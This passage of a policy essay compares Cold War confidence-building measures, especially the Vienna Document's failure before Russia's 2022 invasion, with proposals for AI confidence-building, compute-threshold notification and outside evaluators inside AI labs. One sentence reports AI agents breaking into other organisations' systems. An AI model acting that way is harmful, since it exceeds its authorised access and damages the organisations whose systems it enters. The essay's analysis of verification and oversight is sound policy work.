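In March 2015 Shoigu announced another snap exercise, with 38,000 troops, which grew to about 80,000 within days by Moscow's own count. A host can try to avoid having to invite observers to an alert that lasts more than 72 hours by ending it and starting another, or by describing its parts as separate exercises.

In 2014, Ukraine used the Vienna Document to invite unarmed military observers from other countries. Armed men at the checkpoints into Crimea turned them back several times. The observers could report this to their governments, but they had no way to get through.

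Western governments then proposed lower thresholds and tighter rules on snap exercises. Russia declined to negotiate a new edition, arguing that it made no sense to discuss military openness with an alliance whose policy was to contain Russia. According to Lachowski, Ukraine had proposed in 1998 to make observers compulsory at exercises of 9,000 or more troops, which would have covered Zapad-2017 even at its declared size, but the states did not agree. NATO's own reluctance in the 1990s to bring its everyday training under the rules had helped keep the thresholds unchanged.

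### The test of 2021–22

In March and April 2021 Russia moved about 100,000 troops towards Ukraine's borders and into Crimea. Ukraine demanded an explanation under the Vienna Document. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that Russia moved forces around its own territory as it saw fit, and Russian diplomats did not attend the 10 April meeting that Ukraine had called. On 22 April Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu announced that the troops had completed a readiness test and would return to their bases. Much of their equipment remained near the border.

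A second build-up began in the autumn. By December around 100,000 Russian troops were again near Ukraine, and Moscow published draft treaties demanding that NATO rule out further enlargement. In January 2022 Russian units began arriving in Belarus for a joint exercise, which started on 10 February. Russia and Belarus said the exercise was too small to require notice. NATO expected some 30,000 Russian troops to take part, more than three times the threshold for notice.

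The three Baltic states asked Belarus to explain. On 11 February Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, said Ukraine had asked Russia for a detailed account of its forces near the border and in Crimea. Two days later he said Russia had not answered and called for a meeting with Russia and the other participating states within 48 hours. On 15 February the Russian defence ministry said some units were returning to barracks, but Western governments saw no sign of a real withdrawal.

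Russia also stayed away when the states met in Vienna on 18 February. The American ambassador to the OSCE, Michael Carpenter, told the others that Russia probably had between 169,000 and 190,000 personnel in and near Ukraine, including Russian-backed forces in the east of the country. On 20 February Belarus announced that the exercise, due to end that day, would continue. On 24 February Russia invaded Ukraine from several directions, including from Belarus.

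### Was the refusal a useful warning?

Critics conclude that the Vienna Document failed. In 2022 Europe had stricter rules on exercises than at any time during the Cold War, yet the largest European war since 1945 began with an exercise. Defenders reply that the measures could never have prevented a deliberate attack, but that they did give everyone warning, because an honest government would have answered Ukraine's question and Russia did not. This is the double bind Darilek described, in which an attacker who breaks the rules loses the advantage of surprise.

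The reply is right about the limits of the measures. Lundin says much the same of those of the 1980s, which could not as a rule prevent war. It is weaker on the value of the warning. How much a refusal reveals depends on how often governments refuse when they are not planning an attack. Suppose that an analyst in early February 2022 thought the chance of an invasion was 40%. Let *a* be the chance that Russia would refuse to explain itself if it meant to invade, and *b* the chance that it would refuse if it was bluffing. After a refusal, the chance of an invasion is

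0.4*a* / (0.4*a* + 0.6*b*)

If *a* is 0.95 and *b* is 0.1, the result is about 86%, and the refusal is a strong warning. But Russia had also refused in April 2021 and had not invaded. An analyst who remembered this might have set *b* at 0.7, which gives about 48%. These figures are only illustrative. On those assumptions, the refusal should have worried Ukraine a little more than before but would not have justified much on its own.

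A refusal is a strong warning only when nearly every state usually complies. That was roughly the case in 1987, when the Soviet Union admitted American officers almost as soon as they asked. By 2022, Russia had routinely evaded scrutiny for years through snap exercises, split exercises and thin explanations, so its silence was a weaker warning. The United States had also been warning of an invasion for months based on its own intelligence, which included details that no Vienna Document procedure could have supplied.

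The procedure did have some value for states without such intelligence. Several European governments doubted the American warnings, partly because they remembered the false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. But their own diplomats could see that Russia did not attend. Its absence also undermined its claim to be holding ordinary exercises, which would have been easy to explain.

Even a clear warning helps only if the threatened state acts on it. Ukraine's government took some military precautions but played down the danger in public, in part to protect the economy, and ordered general mobilisation only after the attack had begun. Russia evidently expected to win quickly with or without surprise. In theory, advance notice deters an attack because the attacker needs surprise and would give up without it. It does little to deter a government that thinks its victim is too weak to use the warning.

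### What remains in 2026

Little of the system still operates between Russia and the West. Kosaka, writing in April 2026, lists the steps in its breakdown. Russia suspended its participation in the CFE Treaty in 2007 and withdrew in 2023. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, and Russia followed some months later. In 2023 Russia stopped exchanging information under the Vienna Document.

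The Vienna Document has not lapsed. Because it is a political commitment, it has no withdrawal procedure, and the 2011 edition is still the latest. Other states, which have less to fear from one another, still use it among themselves.

Russia and Belarus held another Zapad exercise in September 2025. Belarus announced about 7,000 troops on its territory, below the threshold for notice, but invited foreign officers anyway, including two Americans. Putin, visiting a training ground in Russia, said that 100,000 troops had taken part. As in the 1970s, foreign officers saw what their hosts chose to show them, and Moscow itself publicized the larger number.

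## What do proposals for AI confidence-building take from the Cold War?

Proposals for AI confidence-building borrow mainly from Cold War agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, above all the 1963 hotline and the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. They borrow little from the CSCE. The best-known texts mention its 1975 measures in a sentence or two, or describe them without naming them, and do not discuss its 1986 inspection rules. The proposals favor light, voluntary measures over treaties. Some of the reasons they give are sound, but the European record contradicts others.

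### From armed forces to AI companies

Michael Horowitz, Lauren Kahn and Casey Mahoney published one of the first academic articles on the subject in 2020, "The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence: A Role for Confidence-Building Measures?" Later authors cite its points that states can change or drop a CBM more easily than a treaty, and that they can start with a small CBM and add others, provided the first steps build trust.

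Horowitz then wrote the CNAS paper of January 2021 with Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official. They list thirteen possible measures for armed forces, as ideas for discussion rather than recommendations. Some involve only talk, such as meetings between academics or a code of conduct. Others would set rules for autonomous weapons, keep them out of certain areas, or mark them so that a rival can tell how autonomous they are. All thirteen rest on the argument that rivals share an interest in avoiding accidental war, whatever else divides them.

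The paper also gives the drawbacks of each idea. For instance, states might tell each other how they test military AI, so that none feels pressed to rush untested systems into service. If this worked, a rival would have more reliable weapons, and a government would have to decide whether it feared those more than unreliable ones. Advance notice of exercises did not raise this problem, because knowing the date of a NATO manoeuvre did not make the Soviet army more capable.

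One of the thirteen ideas, CNAS's suggestion that nuclear powers agree to keep launch decisions in human hands, has since found official support. In 2024, talks between the United States and China led to an agreement to emphasise human control over nuclear command, according to Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*. CNAS had predicted that cheating would do little harm, since most states would sign only if they already meant to act that way. The promise was therefore easy to make, but each side learned little new about the other from it.

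The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) took up the subject in 2022, again for military AI only. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Puscas (2022) argues that a blanket ban is unrealistic and that the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons cannot cover every risk. For example, a drone that strays into a neighbour's airspace during a crisis may have grave consequences without firing at anything. Her paper opened a two-stage project to map the risks and then look for measures that governments might accept. UNIDIR's *AI and International Security* completed the first stage. In a later report with the same main title as her 2022 paper, Puscas (2024) then assessed priorities and possible next steps.

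In 2023 the discussion reached the companies. OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, at the University of California, held a workshop on foundation models, the broad class of general-purpose models to which frontier models belong. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, record the measures that participants proposed:

- crisis hotlines between governments
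- sharing of reports on incidents
- system cards, which describe a model's intended uses, its limits and its test results
- watermarks and other records that show where a piece of AI-generated content came from
- joint red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave
- table-top exercises, in which officials talk through an imaginary crisis
- shared datasets and tests, for example of requests that a model should refuse

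Companies could start on most of these without waiting for a government. Shoker and colleagues also argue that research on safety is separate from research on performance, so a company can share its safety work and keep its performance work secret. CNAS is less sure that the two can be fully separated, at least for weapons, where a safer system is often more useful.

The value of system cards depends heavily on whether outsiders can check them. A card often describes the base model, but the public gets a version with further training, so outsiders struggle to reproduce the results. Shoker and colleagues add that rivals may have reasons to exaggerate or play down what their models can do. A card that nobody can check has the same weakness as the Soviet notice of Zapad-81, which left out the number of troops.

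The United States also issued its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. Shoker and colleagues suggested that governments add the workshop's measures to such commitments. Romansky lists the exchange of practices and help for less experienced states among the declaration's main subjects, counts 58 signatories as of 2023, and describes them as "Western allies" of the United States. The declaration therefore did little to connect rivals. A 2024 resolution on military AI in the UN General Assembly's First Committee drew wider support, with 165 states in favour, but Russia and North Korea voted against it.

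Romansky wrote for a network of European think tanks that includes SIPRI, and she takes the European Union's AI Act of 2024 as her model. The Act sorts civilian uses of AI by risk. It bans some, such as social scoring, puts strict duties on others, and leaves the least risky to voluntary codes. She recommends that talks on military AI copy the Act's focus on risk, turn general principles into specific requirements, involve companies and outside experts, and set up a body to collect information. In her view, the process of negotiating the Act over several years also built confidence among the participants.

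This stretches the idea a long way, because the Act is binding law and the governments that negotiated it did not fear attack by one another. Romansky also writes that the "mere existence" of eight international initiatives on military AI can count as a kind of CBM. A meeting falls well short of the older definition of a CBM, which requires credible evidence that a feared threat is absent. A government with hostile plans can attend a summit and endorse its principles as easily as an honest one can, so a rival learns almost nothing from its attendance.

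### Which precedents the authors cite

Four of these texts use the Cold War as follows.

| Text | CSCE measures | Hotlines | Incidents at Sea | Open Skies | Main model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Helsinki, in one sentence | Yes | Yes, in detail | In passing | Incidents at Sea |
| Puscas, 2022 | Helsinki, briefly | Not by name | Yes, through CNAS | No | None yet |
| Shoker and colleagues | Exercise observers, without naming the CSCE | Yes | Naval "rules of the road", not by name | Yes | Several, mostly from industry |
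| Romansky | A description, without naming Helsinki | In general terms | No | No | EU AI Act |

None of the four proposals cites the Stockholm Document or the Vienna Document. They mention the CSCE less often and less precisely than the agreements between the superpowers. Shoker and colleagues credit the exchange of data on troop movements to the CFE Treaty, although the duty to announce large movements came from the Stockholm Document. Romansky writes that CBMs began as part of arms control for weapons of mass destruction, but the 1975 measures applied to tanks and infantry. CNAS makes a mistake about another precedent, listing the Open Skies Treaty among measures agreed with the Soviet Union, which had ceased to exist three months before the treaty was signed in March 1992.

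The popularity of Incidents at Sea is also less impressive than it looks in the table, because Puscas takes the idea from CNAS, as do Shoker and colleagues. The same few works recur elsewhere. *Trust by Design?*, which calls CBMs for military AI "critical", cites Puscas's 2022 paper and a 2021 article by Horowitz and Kahn. CNAS, Puscas and Romansky all rely on one 1990s study for the history of the measures, Marie-France Desjardins's *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures*, whose subtitle refers to "the Risks of Overselling the Process".

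A plainer reason to prefer the naval model is that American and Chinese forces mostly meet at sea and in the air above it, rather than across a land border with tank divisions on both sides. But the proposals lose something by leaving out the CSCE. CNAS borrows a list of four types of CBM from Desjardins, including "measures to allow for inspections and observers", but none of CNAS's thirteen ideas is of that type. None of the four texts proposes a notice period, a size threshold or a quota of inspections, the details on which negotiators in Stockholm spent most of their time.

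The exception is Miotto, who argues in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* that states inside and outside the OSCE region should draw on the Vienna Document to write CSBMs for military AI. He hopes these would make each side's use of AI more transparent and predictable. The Vienna Document suits this purpose better than the Final Act because it requires states to exchange data, accept inspections and explain unusual activity. But Russia stopped exchanging information under it in 2023, so a supplement on AI would have to begin among states that already trust one another fairly well.

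### An Incidents at Sea agreement for autonomous systems

CNAS's most developed proposal is an "international autonomous incidents agreement", mainly for drones and uncrewed vessels. Navies and air forces send these into disputed waters and airspace, where crews from different countries already harass one another. A human captain can interpret a vague order, such as to defend a territorial claim without starting a war, but an autonomous system follows its programming even in situations its programmers did not expect. It may also be out of radio contact when its government wants to call it back. If it opens fire, the other side will not know whether anyone ordered it to.

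The 1972 agreement set rules for manoeuvres, gave American and Soviet warships ways to signal what they were doing, and set up regular consultations. Horowitz and Scharre also draw on prize law, the rules by which European states once governed the capture of ships in wartime. Warships and privateers spent months beyond the reach of orders, so the rules had to specify in advance which ships they could attack, how to identify themselves, and what they owed captured crews. They see a similar problem in a machine that acts alone for hours or days.

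The new agreement would have several parts:

- rules on how autonomous systems behave when they meet other forces
- information about where states plan to deploy them in disputed areas
- consultations between the armed forces about questions that arise
- possibly a hotline for incidents as they happen

The great advantage of a minimum-distance rule for drones is that other states could check compliance by radar, without seeing the drones' code. Suppose an uncrewed vessel had to stay at least a kilometre from a crewed warship. If one came within 300 metres, both navies would have a record of it. The record would not show why it happened, because a software fault and a deliberate provocation can produce the same track. The navies could therefore establish a breach, but the two states would have to take up the question of intent in consultations.

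CNAS wants rules that states have a selfish reason to keep. One candidate is a "shoot-second posture", under which an autonomous system fires only if someone has fired at it. A government could announce this posture on its own. If every state followed it, no autonomous system would fire first.

That holds only if the machines never mistake something else for an attack. Suppose that, in any one encounter, there is a chance of 1 in 1,000 that a system takes a flare or a collision for hostile fire and shoots. Over 500 encounters, the chance of at least one such mistake is

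1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%

The other side's system would then shoot back, as its own rule required. The figures are only illustrative, but CNAS itself stresses how unreliable AI can be in unfamiliar conditions. The rule would need a human, or at least a delay, between the first shot and the response.

Horowitz and Scharre themselves raise a historical objection, the breakdown of prize law in the First World War. Submarines that surfaced to follow the rules exposed themselves to attack, so governments abandoned the rules rather than stop using submarines. The recent record is also mixed. The United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, but dangerous incidents continued. As a sign of Chinese interest, CNAS points to Senior Colonel Zhou Bo, a Chinese officer who in February 2020 recommended confidence-building measures with the United States that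 would include military AI, citing the 1972 agreement. An article by one officer is weak evidence of what the Chinese government would accept.

### Incident sharing among developers

Despite its similar name, the workshop's proposal on incidents differs in purpose from an agreement like that of 1972, which tries to prevent clashes by setting rules beforehand. Incident sharing spreads knowledge of failures afterwards so that others can avoid them. Shoker and colleagues blur this difference by quoting CNAS's autonomous incidents agreement to introduce their proposal. Their real models come from civilian life, where airlines, hospitals, electric car makers and cybersecurity teams report accidents and near misses to one another.

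In April 2023, public databases of AI incidents consisted mainly of journalists' investigations. One entry concerned a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon. Workshop participants suggested a comparable database for incidents that affect international security, perhaps focused on unusual weaknesses and on behaviour that a model's developers did not expect.

The workshop participants did not settle what counts as an incident, why a company would take part, or how others could verify its reports while it protected trade secrets and users' privacy. On the first question, they usefully distinguished a dangerous new ability, such as designing a chemical or biological agent, from large-scale misuse of known abilities, such as a disinformation campaign. A developer can discover a new ability in its own tests, before any harm occurs, but it usually learns of misuse from its customers' behaviour.

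A small example shows why companies might not report incidents. Suppose five companies each have one incident to report. Filing a report harms a company by 3 units, through embarrassment and lost business, and benefits each of the other four by 1 unit. If all five report, each gains 4 and loses 3, so all are better off. But a company that stays silent while the others report gains 4 and loses nothing. The arrangement therefore needs a condition, such as letting only companies that report read the others' reports. The workshop considered a similar reward for states, offering access to shared data to those that accept monitoring, but doubted that it would tempt the United States or China, which already have plenty of data.

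To protect privacy and trade secrets, Shoker and colleagues list methods from other industries, including anonymous reports, trusted third parties, confidentiality agreements and security audits. The simplest way to share information is an informal meeting between companies that already know each other. A more ambitious system would copy the computer emergency response teams that many countries run for cybersecurity. It would need money and a reliable body with enough staff to check the reports.

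An arrangement among American companies might well make their models safer, but it would not reassure Beijing unless the reports, or some version of them, reached China. Companies would be much warier of sharing them with China, since a report on a weakness can also show how to exploit it. The workshop paper lists no Chinese institution among the affiliations of its 23 authors. The 1971 promise about nuclear accidents, which the paper does not mention, bound governments rather than manufacturers. The channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 is also between governments.

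### Two subjects under one name

The two proposals show why military AI and frontier models need separate treatment.

| | Military AI | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Who would act | Armed forces and defence ministries | Companies, with or without their governments |
| Main dangers the authors name | Clashes and escalation that nobody intended | Accidents, misuse, the spread of weapons, false content in a crisis |
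| Typical measures | Rules of conduct, markings, closed areas, human control of nuclear launch | Incident reports, system cards, joint testing, watermarks |
| Usual precedent | Incidents at Sea | Aviation, medicine, cybersecurity |

Hotlines could serve both purposes. Most other measures fit only one, yet authors move between the two with little warning. Shoker and colleagues illustrate the dangers of foundation models with the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, after its Aegis combat system misidentified the aircraft. They admit that such cases involve only related technologies. The case shows how crews can trust a machine too much, but a navy would have to fix that through training, and a company's system card for a chatbot would not help.

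SIPRI's survey of developments in 2024 covers military AI in one section and the risks that civilian AI creates for international peace in others. Romansky makes the fair point that the two are hard to separate, because armed forces buy a great deal of AI that companies developed for civilians. This is true of the software, but different people would have to carry out measures for military and civilian AI, and different evidence would satisfy a rival.

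### The OSCE's cyber measures

Puscas (2022) cites two sets of CBMs that the OSCE negotiated for information and communication technologies. They are an intermediate case between CBMs for tanks and CBMs for AI models and, like the latter, they deal with software. The participating states, including Russia and the United States, adopted eleven voluntary measures in December 2013 and added five in March 2016.

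The measures mostly involve discussion and exchanging information. States share their views on threats, describe their national strategies and the agencies responsible for them, and consult one another when an incident might cause political or military tension. Measures added in 2016 include protected channels of communication and responsible reporting of software flaws that an attacker could use. The measures do not provide for inspections or require states to announce their cyber operations in advance.

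Under the most practical measure, each state names a contact point. A government that detects an attack apparently coming from another country can call that country's contact to ask about it, and may learn that criminals or a third country are using computers there. States update the contact details every year, and the OSCE occasionally tests whether anyone answers. The advantage over a hotline between leaders is that the call reaches officials who understand the problem.

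There is little evidence that the OSCE's cyber measures prevent conflict. Puscas cites them as an example of how confidence-building measures have spread, but gives no case in which they calmed a dispute. They did not prevent the NotPetya attack of June 2017, which struck Ukraine first and then damaged companies around the world. The American and British governments attributed the attack to the Russian military. Russia, Ukraine, the United States and Britain all belong to the OSCE. A contact point helps when a government has nothing to hide or wants to contain an incident, but it is of little use when that government launched the attack deliberately and plans to deny it.

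CNAS is pessimistic about cyber diplomacy in general. It blames the lack of agreed definitions and some countries' wish to avoid any limits on what they do. Romansky is more hopeful. She concludes from cyber diplomacy that states can write guidelines for a technology that spreads quickly and has both civilian and military uses. The OSCE measures support that conclusion, since rivals did agree on them, though the measures committed them to very little.

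### Do the reasons for preferring CBMs hold up?

Shoker and colleagues give speed as a main advantage of confidence-building measures over treaties, because AI changes quickly, developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, and treaty talks involve many governments. The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons show that large negotiations are slow even when the result isn't binding. They began in 2014 and by 2019 had produced eleven guiding principles. The Stockholm Document took 32 months to negotiate, while the CFE Treaty, which is legally binding and far more intrusive, took about 20. The hotline agreement, which had only two parties, came eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. The number of states negotiating, and how much they want a result, probably affect speed more than legal form does.

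The claim that states can easily revise CBMs does not fit the later European record, because the OSCE states have not managed to revise the Vienna Document since 2011. The same paper's claim that CBMs are easier to discard is correct.

A better argument for voluntary measures is that they commit governments to less. They don't stake a government's reputation as heavily as a treaty does, and Puscas notes that CBMs need not limit what technology a state develops. But a government can also drop them more easily, as Moscow did when it stopped inviting NATO observers after 1979. CNAS also worries that, because democracies tend to comply with what they sign, one that held back its own military AI to respect a code of conduct could be exposed if a rival cheated.

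On trust, the proposals' own examples are discouraging. In February 2023, after a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a hotline call from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. Shoker and colleagues report several explanations, including that Chinese officers see transparency as a disadvantage and that nobody in their system wants to take the blame for a mistake. They conclude that a hotline may work only if both sides already agree to some extent about the danger. CNAS similarly concedes that military dialogues are hardest to hold when states need them most.

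The most encouraging case in this literature is the disputed Himalayan border between India and China. The two countries' rules for the border did not prevent deadly clashes in 2020, but the soldiers mostly avoided firearms, in line with agreements of 1996 and 2005, and CNAS thinks this probably kept the number of deaths down. The rule worked even while the armies were fighting. It also governed conduct, and each side could see on the spot whether the other followed it, so the case supports an agreement on autonomous systems better than it supports the exchange of documents.

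Supporters also hope that states can begin without agreeing on definitions. Romansky describes talks on military AI that stalled over definitions, and she values loose terms such as "responsible AI" because they let governments with different views keep talking. The OSCE's cyber measures similarly invited each state to supply a list of its own terms with explanations. This is enough for talks, but a duty to report needs clearer definitions, such as the CSCE's threshold of 25,000 troops. The workshop ran into this problem when it could not decide what counted as an incident.

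## What could rivals notify, observe and inspect in AI?

Rival governments could begin notifying each other of large training runs now, and inspectors could count the chips in any data centre they were allowed to enter. Nobody can yet check reliably what the chips are computing. A rival could therefore confirm the parts of a notice about buildings and hardware, but would have to take most of the rest on trust. Outside observers have started working inside American AI companies, but the companies set the terms and would be unlikely to offer them to a foreign competitor.

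### Counting compute instead of troops

The Stockholm rules counted troops and tanks, which a foreign officer could see in a field. Proposals for AI mostly count training compute, which is invisible but easy to estimate. The estimate multiplies the number of chips by their speed, by the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and by the time they run. Suppose a company trains a model for 42 days on 100,000 chips. Each can perform 10^15 FLOP per second, about the speed of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, and achieves 40% of that. The run performs

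100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,628,800 seconds ≈ 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP

Compute is only a stand-in for danger. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, admit as much. They would rather see governments approve a safety case, a documented argument that a model is safe, but they think the field understands AI safety too poorly to build a rule on that. Compute has the practical advantage that a developer knows roughly how much it will use before it starts. (Thirteen thousand troops was a stand-in too, since a smaller force can also start a war.)

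There is no agreement on where to set the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which give a figure. Those four would forbid training above levels that range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a factor of a thousand. Two of them would ban the 42-day run outright, and the other two would require a licence for it. A notification rule needs less agreement, because a run that crosses the threshold does not have to stop.

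Two of the proposals also set thresholds for how fast a cluster of chips can compute. They would require a licence from 10^17 or 10^18 FLOP per second, which is 100 or 1,000 chips like those in the example. Like the Stockholm tank figure, these thresholds are based on hardware that can be counted, so they apply to a site whatever its owner claims to be doing there.

Just as an army could split one exercise into several to stay below the threshold, an AI developer could train a model in stages under different names, or at several sites at once. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) assume as a precaution that developers will soon be able to spread a training run over distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. A notification rule would have to count the total compute that goes into a model, across all stages and sites.

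### A notice on the Stockholm form

The run and dates in the notice below are invented, but the headings follow the 1986 Stockholm Document. The last column lists what a rival could check from outside.

| Heading | Entry | Can a rival check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name and purpose | "Heron", a general-purpose model for commercial use | No |
| States involved | State A, as host and as the developer's home | Mostly, from the ownership of the chips |
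| Level of command | The developer's head of research | No |
| Dates | 1 March to 11 May 2027, with notice by 18 January | Hardly |
| Forces | 100,000 chips, drawing about 100 MW | Roughly, from the cooling equipment |
| Total compute | 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP | Only an upper limit |
| Area | One data centre, with coordinates | Yes, by satellite |
| Phases | Pre-training to 11 April on all the chips, then 30 days of reinforcement learning on 20,000 | No |
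| Changes from the calendar | Start two weeks later than listed | Yes, against the calendar |
| Related activities | Safety tests from 12 May | No |

Rivals could check far less of this form than of the 1986 one. They could confirm the site and the rough number of chips, and calculate that the chips could perform at most about 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP if they ran at full speed for all 72 days. But a data centre used to train a model looks much the same from above as one used to answer customers' questions. Harack and colleagues conclude that a state's own monitoring is of limited use for learning what another state computes.

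The European Union already has a notification duty of this kind for companies. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer must notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once the model meets the threshold or the developer knows that it will. The requirement to notify in advance is important because the 100,000 chips would pass 10^25 FLOP in under three days. If a company waited until then and took the full two weeks, the run would already be about 17 days old when the Commission was notified.

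The duty to notify the European Commission shows that companies can count and report their compute. It is weaker evidence that rivals would share this information, because the Commission is a regulator with legal powers over anyone who sells in its market, and developers have no reason to fear that it will build a competing model. Extending the duty to rivals would mean giving the information to a foreign government before the training run starts.

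### Zone, calendar and short notice

Under the CSCE rule, the host state had to give notice of an exercise, and so did any other state whose own share of it reached the threshold. An AI agreement needs both requirements. If a Chinese company rented chips in Malaysia, an agreement between Washington and Beijing would not bind Malaysia, so Beijing would have to give notice of the training run. The agreement's zone of application would therefore have to be defined by company rather than by territory.

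That is feasible for most chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research institute, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million are in China, with no named owner. The remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to check a chip's location by timing its reply to a message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a two-millisecond round trip puts the chip within 200 km of the server. The method needs no new technology, but nobody uses it for export controls yet.

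An annual calendar would suit data centres better than training runs. A 100 MW data centre takes a long time to plan, and permits and satellite images already reveal much about it, so governments could easily list the large sites due to open the next year. Training runs are more like military alerts. A company that has the chips can start one within hours, or postpone one because an earlier model disappointed. A calendar entry with a 14-day start window, as in the 1986 Stockholm Document, would often be wrong for innocent reasons, and states would have to tolerate many corrections.

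States could also adapt the ban on very large exercises outside the calendar by promising not to carry out any training run above, say, 10^27 FLOP unless they had listed it the previous November. This would prevent sudden large runs by governments that kept the promise, but a government that broke it could hide a training run more easily than an exercise involving 75,000 soldiers.

### Why a compute threshold ages

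European armies shrank over about a decade until hardly any exercise was large enough to require notification. A compute threshold could lose its usefulness much faster.

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If the amount needed halved every year (a round figure for illustration), training a model that took 10^25 FLOP in 2024 would take about 1.25 × 10^24 in 2027, and it would fall below the threshold at which its developer has to notify anyone. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that any threshold has to come down over time. They add that better chips fit the same compute into smaller buildings, and that new training methods can use scattered machines with slow connections.

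Developers also do more of the training after pre-training, the stage that thresholds were designed for. In pre-training, a model learns from a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, which follows, it attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards success. A limit on pre-training alone would miss this later training, so the strictest proposal in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, by Scher and colleagues, sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for it. Compute is also harder to count in reinforcement learning, because much of it goes into generating the attempts, which is the same kind of work as answering a customer.

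A threshold for training compute would not cover the compute used to run a finished model. A model often does better on a hard problem if it can work on it for longer, and a company can run thousands of copies at once. A rival might worry more about 100,000 chips running an existing model on weapons research than about the training of the next model.

Several replacements are on offer:

- **Capacity.** States notify sites with more than a certain number of chips, whatever the chips do. This covers training and use alike, but gives little idea of purpose.
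- **Ability.** States notify models that pass certain tests. The AI Act already lets the Commission designate a model on grounds other than compute, such as its abilities and its number of users. But nobody knows the test results until the model exists, so this cannot give advance notice.
- **The developer.** The duty falls on companies above a certain size. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 takes this approach. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), it will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from 2028. A government laboratory has no revenue, so rivals would need another measure of size.

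None of these is clearly better than compute by itself. A rule triggered by either the number of chips at a site or the total compute for a model would be harder to evade than a rule with only one of those triggers, much as the tank threshold caught armoured units with few soldiers. Whatever unit it uses, the agreement should say when the threshold will fall. The European Commission can change the EU threshold itself, but rivals have no such body and could fail to agree on changes, as the OSCE states did over the Vienna Document.

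### Observers inside the laboratories

AI companies have let outsiders test their models before release for some years, but only for short periods. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) gives details for what appears to be OpenAI's GPT-5. The testers included two government bodies, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the British AI Security Institute (AISI). The longest continuous access for any outside tester was between two and three weeks. At least one tester could use a version without the safety training and filters that the public version has.

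In September 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, Anthropic promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work within the company with access much like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Later that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a pledge to work with an external auditor or evaluator.

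Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun giving outside evaluators access to their internal work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, was receiving employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, who can see unfinished models, source code and training data "based on what each evaluation needs", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, the kind of activity that a pre-training threshold misses. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued that access by need is less than Altman had promised, which he saw as a retreat.

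The arrangement resembles observation under the Helsinki Final Act more than under the Stockholm Document. The host decides whom to invite, what they see and on what conditions, and no other party can complain of a breach. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic's first choice, the consulting firm Accenture, already ran a joint business with it, and that Anthropic pays for the evaluation. One of Anthropic's own conditions is that evaluators should not depend on it financially. Some duties are coming, however. Besides the Illinois audits, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models commits signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access and time.

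Companies and evaluators have argued most about publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, but that Anthropic's talks with some of them had progressed within days. Anthropic now says that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. The companies also fear that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. One precaution under discussion is to have employees watch evaluators work, as host officers accompanied every inspector after 1986.

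A review that METR began before the September pledges gives some idea of how much such an observer learns. Its researchers saw internal data at Anthropic and interviewed staff, and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&amp;D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and which conclusions depended on the missing parts, whereas an observer at a Warsaw Pact exercise in 1979 had no right to make such disclosures.

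Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results mean much outside the settings of the test. Under the Stockholm Document, observers were meant to confirm that a military exercise was "non-threatening in character". An experienced officer can judge that from how the troops deploy, but a general-purpose model gives no similar sign of its purpose, because the same model can write software for a hospital or an air force.

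### Could a rival state send an observer?

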